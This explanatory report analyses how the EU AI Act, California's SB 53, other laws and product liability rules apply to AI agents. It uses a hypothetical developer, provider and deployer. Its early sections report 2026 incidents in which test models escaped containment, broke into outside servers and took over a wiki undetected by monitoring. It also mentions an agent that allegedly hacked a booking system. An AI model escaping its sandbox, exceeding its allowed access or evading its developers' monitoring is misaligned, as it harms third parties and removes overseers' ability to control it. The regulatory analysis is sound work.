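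The Commission also reads the rules broadly for unreleased models. It told Soares that the duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the Act support this reading. For instance, the duty to notify the Commission about a very large model can arise before training ends. Under the Code of Practice, companies are also expected to manage risks during development.

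But according to The Next Web, Article 55's duties start only when a model is placed on the market. One way to reconcile the two positions is to read the duties as also covering the earlier development of any model that A eventually sells. If A released the escaped model in December, the Commission could examine how A had tested it in July. But the duties would never apply if A abandoned the model, so A could improve its legal position by scrapping it, even though the hospital supplier would have suffered the same damage.

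### When staff already use the model

Developers often use their best models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before its release. Such internal use gives the Commission another argument, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU.

That phrase applies to AI systems, and Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market. To fill the gap, Pistillo cites Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Suppose A's programmers in Dublin have spent two months using the new model through a coding agent. On this reading, the model has been on the market since their first day, even though A has no customers for it.

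A can answer that, under another part of the same recital, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that only tidies A's internal files might be exempt, but one that writes code for A's commercial products probably would not be. A could also keep the model away from its EU staff, although Pistillo argues that the Act may still apply if those staff use the model's output.

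The argument is plausible, but it does not cover every escape. Pistillo himself reads Article 2(8) as exempting the period before any deployment, internal or external. If the model escapes during a test that is A's first use of it, A has not yet put it into service. Two developers with identical models and accidents could therefore have different duties because one had let its programmers use the model a week earlier.

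The Commission has not committed to Pistillo's reading. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". His objection is reasonable, because a developer needs to know before it starts a test whether the rules apply.

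### Can a model put itself on the market?

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a third argument. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "then it has an impact on the EU market". Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

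The comparison explains why escapes deserve regulation, but it does not fit the wording of the Act. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and making it available means *supplying* it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". A supplied nothing to the hospital supplier, even though the escape affected that business. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

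Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, objects that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A court might sympathise, because the Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but it would still need a provision that company A had broken.

### What OpenAI had to report

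Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For AI systems, the Act defines a serious incident by its result:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The takeover of the wiki fits none of these easily. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, and the agents stole nothing. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web observes that neither text sets an obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that has no concrete consequence.

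A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadline, if it had one. Soares reports that OpenAI filed nothing on the May incident involving RubyGems, and that the Commission has acknowledged this. She says the Act required a report on that incident, which would be true only if the Act already applied to the models in the test.

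According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The company promised to publish a framework. A voluntary framework could cover harmless escapes that the Act's definition misses, but a company can only report what it notices, and OpenAI's monitoring had not detected the wiki takeover. The Commission's scientific advisers have also warned that many incidents may go unreported.

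### The Commission's inquiries

The duties for advanced models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026. Tech Policy Press noted that these powers took effect days after the Hugging Face breach became public.

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, as saying on 9 October that the questions covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The questions also covered outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Euronews the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal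 requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

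According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is better than the comparison with a virus because it concerns what the companies did before the escape and does not require the escape to count as a sale. It works well for GPT-5.6 Sol, but for a model that OpenAI never released, the Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks had begun.

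### California's rules start with training

SB 53 avoids much of this argument because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. A could therefore have duties under the law before it has a product. If A's revenue is also large enough, it must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this explicit reference to internal use with the EU Act, which does not mention internal deployment.

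A must also follow its own framework. If A promised in its framework to cut test models off from the internet and failed to do so, the state could act whether or not the model was on sale. The weakness of this approach is that companies write their own promises and can make them vague. In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

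SB 53's reporting duties are narrower than its rules on internal use. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and neither the Hugging Face breach nor the wiki takeover is known to have hurt anyone. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation meant to provoke such deception. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

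California therefore regulates A earlier than the EU does, but may learn less about what went wrong. Under California's law, A might not have to report that one of its models had entered a hospital supplier's servers if nobody was injured. The EU's definition of a serious incident is somewhat wider because it includes serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but the Act may not apply here.

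### Hacking laws and human intent

Ordinary criminal law does not depend on a sale or on training compute. A person who broke into the hospital supplier's servers would be committing a crime even if they used an unfinished prototype. When an agent breaks in, it is harder to identify a person who committed the crime. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out that computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder who acts with intent. A's engineers intended their model to attack only a simulated target.

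Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a similar assessment from legal experts who spoke to Bloomberg. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says nobody might be liable for some acts by an agent that would be criminal if a person did them.

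This gap is probably narrower than it sounds. If A's engineers learned on Monday that the model was inside the supplier's servers and let it continue until Friday, a prosecutor could point to a human decision. Careless preparation is harder to prosecute, because leaving a test machine connected to the internet may be negligent but is not the same as intending to break in.

Other authorities have more room to act. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face breach, a claim that OpenAI calls completely without merit. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Liability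 would depend on the developer's precautions, so nobody would have to prove that an engineer intended the attack.

### How much depends on the market

For A, the result under the EU Act depends heavily on the model's commercial status on the day it escaped.

| A's model when it escapes | Likely position under the EU AI Act | Main argument on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | A has a provider's duties, and the testing exemption does not fit | The test version was a different model |
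| Unreleased, but A's EU staff use it for work | Uncertain, though Recital 97 supports applying the Act | The use was purely internal |
| Unreleased, and A has only tested it | Probably exempt | The duties start with training, or the escape itself affected the market |

None of these differences affects the hospital supplier, which has an intruder on its servers in every case. They also matter little under SB 53 or hacking law. In that sense, the market trigger is a poor fit for the risk. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on sale. That works for lifts and toys, which rarely reach the public before they are sold, but an AI agent can escape during testing.

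Even so, the exemption serves a good purpose, because developers need to test dangerous abilities and a rule that treated every experiment as a product launch would discourage them from doing so. Lagodinsky thinks the Act will need updating if it turns out not to cover escapes, because the risk arises as soon as the technology exists, even if the public can't yet buy it.

Legislators could keep the exemption for contained tests but end it once a model acts on a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The Commission would then not need to argue that an escaped model had been supplied to anyone. The amendment would also have to specify which duties apply from that point, starting with a duty to notify the owner.

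## What can a regulator do to a product, and what to a company?

A regulator can enforce a rule by acting on a product, for example by ordering its withdrawal from the market, or on a company, for example by fining it or inspecting its offices. EU authorities can do both, and they can also fine a company that ignores an order about its product. California, New York and South Korea rely almost entirely on measures against companies.

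### Powers over the product

Most of the EU's product powers come from the Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law that also covers goods such as toys. In the text published by EUR-Lex (2024), Article 16 tells an authority that finds a non-compliant product to set the responsible company a deadline for correcting it. Depending on the problem, the company may have to:

- bring the product into compliance;
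- stop offering it;
- withdraw or recall it and alert the public;
- destroy it or make it inoperable;
- add warnings, or meet conditions before selling it again.

An authority may require warnings or impose conditions only if the risk is limited to certain circumstances or users. If B's agent misjudged only foreign degrees, for instance, the authority could make B warn employers not to rely on it for candidates with such degrees. If a company doesn't act, the authority must itself ensure that the product leaves the market or that its sale is restricted.

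An authority can also cut off online access to a product, but only to eliminate a serious risk when nothing else would work. It must first demand that the relevant content be removed or that users be warned. If that fails, it can require online service providers to restrict access, including by asking a third party to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues read this power as covering the programming interfaces through which customers reach an AI system. That reading is plausible for an interface that C uses directly, but less certain for the one through which B's software calls A's model, because the provision is written with end users in mind.

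Before issuing any of these orders, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can skip this step in urgent cases.

### Powers over the company

Inspectors can demand documents and details of a company's supply chain, enter its business premises and make unannounced visits. They can also obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. To test the hiring agent, an inspector could pose as an employer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. Each country decides whether its authority may use these powers directly or must ask a court first.

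An investigation can begin with a complaint from anyone, including a rejected candidate, or with a provider's own report of a serious incident.

Article 99 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets three ceilings for fines:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most of the duties of providers, deployers and other operators;
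- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. Small mid-caps also get the lower figure, except for banned practices. Suppose B sells an agent that fails the accuracy requirement. If B is a small company with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million. If it is a large company with a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

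Model providers come under a separate provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For A, with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be €150 million. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than a year's sales, although any fine must be proportionate.

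### Hosted, installed or published

The effect of an order depends heavily on who controls the copies that are running.

If B hosts the agent on its own servers, a regulator can have it corrected or stopped for every employer with a single order to B. Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 worked this way, since OpenAI ran the service itself. But B can also change the agent between the complaint and the inspection, so investigators need B to preserve the version that caused the trouble.

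Suppose instead that C has installed the agent on its own computers. A withdrawal stops B from selling more copies but leaves C's copy running. A recall works only if B can disable that copy remotely or C removes it. If the installed agent still sends requests to A's model over the internet, A can also cut it off. If everything runs locally, the authority has to deal with C. The AI Act allows this because it extends market surveillance powers to deployers. But if B has 800 such customers, the authority may have to check all 800.

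Product remedies are weakest when A has published its model's weights (the trained parameters), because anyone can then download and run the model. An authority can fine A and order it to stop distributing the model, but A cannot retrieve the existing copies. The authority can still pursue B for an agent built on one of those copies, since B has its own duties as a provider. It can do little about someone who runs the model privately at home.

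EU legislators have accepted this limit in at least one case, the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. A recital to the ban, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), suggests that providers who keep control through a platform or web interface could follow up reports of misuse. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including through "open-source releases".

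Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and that some actions are irreversible. By the time B switches off a faulty hiring agent, C may have filled the job.

### Who enforces the EU Act

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In the usual example, national authorities therefore supervise B and C, and the AI Office supervises A.

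The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If A sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise A, but C's national authority would still supervise C. After a wrongful rejection, the AI Office might examine whether A's agent was accurate enough, while the national authority examined whether C's recruiters had overseen it properly. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

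The new Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a national authority over these systems, and some extra ones. It can order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works, and keep any data needed for the investigation. This addresses the problem of a hosted agent changing before anyone can examine it. The Office's officials can question staff and seal premises, but they need help from national authorities, and sometimes the police, if a company obstructs them.

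The AI Office can accept a company's promises to comply and make them legally binding instead of finding a breach. If it finds one, it can fine the company up to the 3% ceiling for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, whereas national authorities can impose fines under that ceiling only for breaches of certain listed duties. It can also impose daily penalties until the company complies. If the maximum daily penalty is read as 5% of average daily turnover, it would be about €685,000 for A.

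A national authority that suspects A of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. It can act sooner, but four months is a long time if the agent is screening candidates every day.

The Commission can also ask A to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can choose whether to do this after a serious incident, while the Act expressly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A risks a fine if it refuses the request. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting penalty amounts, but does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers.

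### Smaller penalties elsewhere

The maximum penalties are much lower in the American state laws and in South Korea.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Orders about the product or its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems built on the same company's model | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, €35 million or 7% for banned practices | Correction, withdrawal, recall, restricted access |
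| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general, through the courts | $1 million per violation | None in the act itself |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney general, through the courts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the act itself |
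| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Attorney general, under consumer protection law | $20,000 per violation | A court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 | The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach |

A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so SB 53's fines alone are unlikely to deter A. The attorney general could allege several violations, and a public lawsuit might worry A's customers and investors more than the penalty would.

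Colorado's lower figure may be more serious for an employer than it looks, because the state's consumer protection law counts a separate violation for each consumer. If C failed to notify 500 candidates, the theoretical maximum would be $10 million.

South Korea's penalties are the weakest. The ministry can fine a company only for failing to tell users about AI in advance, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order. If B has no risk management plan, the ministry has to order it to make one before it can fine B. The ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

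### Which part caused the incident

The EU Act requires providers to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link between it and their system or model. That link is hard to establish for an agent because the evidence is spread across several companies. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement to report the results.

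Suppose the hiring agent rejects several qualified nurses. D may have returned wrong degree records, A's model may have misread correct ones, or C may have changed a setting. The authority can get logs from C and technical documents from B. It can also make B identify its suppliers, which would include D. But D has no role under the Act that would clearly oblige it to give the authority access to its own files.

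Under Article 75(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the national authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get information about A's model itself. If that fails, it has to ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to comply by making an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory would also show an investigator where to look.

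However, an authority doesn't always have to prove the cause. B is responsible for the whole agent's compliance, so if tests show that the agent is not accurate enough for hiring, B is in breach whichever component is at fault. This is an advantage of setting requirements for the system as a whole. The authority still needs to know the cause to choose the right correction, because retraining A's model would not fix D's database. The cause also affects the size of a fine, since Article 99 requires authorities to consider the company's degree of responsibility.

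### Companies that are abroad, gone or split up

Authorities in different EU countries can ask each other for information or enforcement action. If the German authority needs information that only its Irish counterpart can obtain, the Irish authority normally has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

These arrangements apply only within the EU, and the AI Office may enter only premises in the EU. If B is in Canada and ignores a fine, an EU authority may struggle to collect it. Product measures are more useful in this case because, without B's cooperation, an authority can restrict access to B's service or order C to stop using it.

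The same is true if B has been dissolved. Fining B would be pointless, but C may still be running B's agent, which perhaps only B could update. The authority can still act through C or a firm that hosts the software. If C has closed too and the agent is running on a forgotten cloud account, the cloud company may be the only one able to stop it, provided someone can connect the agent to that account. One proposal for making that connection is to require agents to be registered.

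Splitting a business into affiliates is a less effective way to avoid EU enforcement. If A put its model in one subsidiary and its hiring agent in another, the AI Office would still supervise both, because the amended Article 75 covers companies in the same "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the maximum fine would depend on the whole group's turnover.

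A large group would also find it hard to get the lower ceiling by putting the agent in a small subsidiary. The Omnibus defines small and medium-sized enterprises by a Commission recommendation that counts the staff and finances of linked companies.

### Too few inspectors

Gardhouse and colleagues put the AI Office's staff at 125 in late 2025, short of its goal of 140. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commissioner Virkkunen has since told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The news site Forkast more recently put the total at roughly 165, but the Commissioner's figure is more reliable.

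The office has few staff for its work. Gardhouse and colleagues compare it with METR, which employs about 30 people and studies almost only the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The research organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

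Pay is part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues found that senior technical jobs at the AI Office paid $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also cites slow recruitment and pressure to represent all the member states. The office also needs computing power for its own tests, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for obtaining it.

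The Omnibus gave the office more systems to supervise but did not specify a number of extra staff. It requires "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process. The office may recover the full cost of its enforcement work on these systems from companies that break the rules, but it cannot charge companies that turn out to have complied. Any fines it collects over these systems go into the EU's general budget.

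National authorities, which will supervise most hiring agents, have similar difficulties. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for the country's authority, which would also have to run a supervised testing scheme and a help desk for businesses.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, no publicly known decision under the EU AI Act had fined a company or ordered the withdrawal or recall of an AI system or model. Forkast reported that the AI Office issued no formal fines in the 32 days after 2 August. Since then, the Commission has been questioning companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but has not announced a penalty. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the previous year as one of support and technical dialogue with model providers, and the office's future use of its powers as difficult to predict.

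Timing partly explains the lack of decisions. The main duties for hiring agents don't start until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine B for an inaccurate agent. Some decisions may also take time to become public. The AI Office must publish its decisions on systems that a company builds on its own model, but Article 101 contains no similar duty for fines on model providers. National authorities report their fines to the Commission only once a year.

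There are no publicly known penalties under the other laws either. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but RAISE and Colorado's law have not started to apply, and South Korea is still in its grace period for fines.

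## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

Fines for breaking AI laws go to public funds, so a rejected applicant receives none of the money. To get compensation, the applicant normally has to bring a separate claim and show that a company's conduct or product caused a loss that the law covers. B could fail to register its agent and owe no compensation because nobody was harmed, or it could comply with every regulation and still owe money to someone its agent injured.

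### The EU's law on defective products

The EU's main liability law for AI is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under both directives, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

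The new Directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The Directive's introduction specifies that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so B is one. C would be one too if it built an agent for its own use.

Suppose B also sells an agent that controls the heating in private homes. It runs on A's model and relies on a weather service from D. One January night the agent turns the heating off, and burst pipes cause €30,000 of damage. The homeowner can claim from B, which is liable for the whole product, including any component it built in or agreed to. If a defect in A's model made the agent defective, the homeowner can also claim from A. D's service counts as a component if the agent cannot do part of its job without it.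 The homeowner can collect the full €30,000 from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others.

This defines D's position more clearly than the AI Act does. The rules are less helpful if the homeowner connects a service that B never approved. B does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. The service's supplier might not be liable either, because the Directive does not treat a service on its own as a product. The homeowner could still argue that B's agent was defective because B should have foreseen the effect of such connections.

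If B is outside the EU, the homeowner can claim from the importer or from B's authorised representative. Under the AI Act, that representative mainly keeps documents and answers questions, but it may owe the whole €30,000 on this claim.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. The European Parliament and Council added that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Therefore, if B still controls the software, it cannot escape liability just by showing that its agent worked properly on the day of sale.

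B has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while B controlled the product. This could matter for agents, because nobody yet has a reliable test for unpredictable drift. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product, so the homeowner's chances could differ between countries.

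The homeowner also needs evidence that only B has. A court can order B to disclose it, and must presume that the agent was defective if B refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if the homeowner shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. B can try to rebut these presumptions.

A product's breach of regulation can help the claimant here, because a court must presume the product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

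### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Its introduction rules out claims based solely on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, which excludes most of the harm a hiring agent is likely to cause.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Rejects a qualified applicant, who loses a year's salary | No, because the loss is purely financial |
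| Ranks an applicant low because of age | No, because discrimination alone is not covered |
| Causes an applicant medically recognised psychological harm | Possibly, if the applicant can prove a safety defect and its effect |
| Deletes an applicant's family photos | Yes, unless the applicant can recover them at no cost |
| Deletes C's personnel files | No, because C is a company and uses the files professionally |

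A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an unreleased model escapes during a test, as several did in 2026, its developer could therefore have a defence under both this law and the AI Act.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

Losses outside the product liability rules fall mostly under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission said the proposal would help, for example, people who faced discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment.

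In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants will therefore not get the help designed for them, while the homeowner with burst pipes can rely on new presumptions. An applicant who sues C for carelessness may have to prove how that carelessness led to the agent's decision, and the rules of proof differ between member states.

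Applicants still have some claims despite the withdrawal. Under EU equality law, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. This works best against C, which made the hiring decision. EU data protection law gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach, which might support a claim against D over an inaccurate degree record. The withdrawn proposal would have been most useful against B, which has the technical evidence but no direct relationship with the applicant.

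### Negligence, products and agency in the United States

American claimants rely mainly on state law, and have three broad routes to compensation for harm caused by an agent.

In a *negligence* claim, the injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under *product liability*, sellers must pay for injuries caused by defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which makes the test similar to the one for negligence. They have not settled when software counts as a product. In both kinds of claim, courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial losses.

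Agency law makes one person responsible for what another does on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because a legal agent has to be a person. Courts can instead treat the software as a tool of the company that uses it, or treat its supplier as that company's agent.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether the developer had tested for such behaviour and whether the user should have expected it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence can be hard to prove while standards for reasonable AI safety are still emerging.

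Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, points out that a court does not always need to know how an AI system works. If a driverless car runs a red light, the court can infer fault from the circumstances. That inference would be harder in a hiring case, because one rejection among hundreds may look normal.

### Blaming the AI in California

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

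The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this defence had worked. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The tribunal's reasoning fits the UK regulators' view that an organisation remains responsible when its agent acts autonomously.

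AB 316 bars that argument but does not make anyone automatically liable. An injured person still has to prove every part of the claim, such as carelessness, causation and loss. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records a 2 September amendment that addressed this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

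If the heating agent had harmed a family in California, B could not argue that the agent acted by itself. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that D's false weather data caused it. Those arguments concern what B could have known and what D did, though a jury may find them similar to the prohibited one. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. A company cannot blame the agent, but the family could still lose if every company had taken reasonable care.

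### The Workday hiring case

The leading American case on hiring software is against Workday, which supplies the software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday platforms, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

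US anti-discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be such an agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of choosing whom to interview, and that its software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. Lin found that it made no difference whether software or a person performed the task.

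Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not their agent, it appears that nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Under her reading, the vendor can be liable as the employers' agent.

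The decision allowed the case to continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated. Some later rulings have favoured the applicants and others Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In June 2026 the court held that under California law Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers were liable too. A month earlier, another judge had refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also failed to get the employers' data through Workday. They may sue Workday, but will find it harder to prove their case without this evidence.

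More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up this group. Workday argues that customers switch on and configure its features, and that it "made none of the decisions" the group is challenging. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, these people would have to sue individually, which few could afford to do over one lost job.

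### Deciding or supplying a tool

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes distinguishing vendors like Workday from companies that only supply tools by how much of the decision the employer has handed over. Under this test, a company whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them is the employer's agent, but one that supplies a candidate database without scoring or filtering people is not. If the software makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them.

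Under this test, B would probably be C's agent and D would not. Chang excludes companies that publish a model for others to run, because the employer has not delegated anything to them. The same reasoning probably protects A when B buys access to A's model, since C has not asked A to do anything.

Employers remain liable for discrimination even when they delegate hiring, so Chang's approach adds B as a defendant while C, the employer, remains liable. But B's liability would depend partly on how carefully C's recruiters work, which B may not know. Chang also treats the court's order, a California regulation and Mobley's latest complaint as independent support for the theory, but the complaint is weak support because lawyers wrote it to win this case.

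California's employment rules are stronger evidence. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even if an automated system makes the decisions.

### Google's AI summaries in Germany

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the information themselves, and did not accept that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

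Schneier explains the ruling through an old distinction between carriers, such as telephone companies, which are not liable for what callers tell each other, and publishers, such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. Google is closer to a newspaper here because its system writes the summary, whereas a traditional list of search results mostly points to other people's words.

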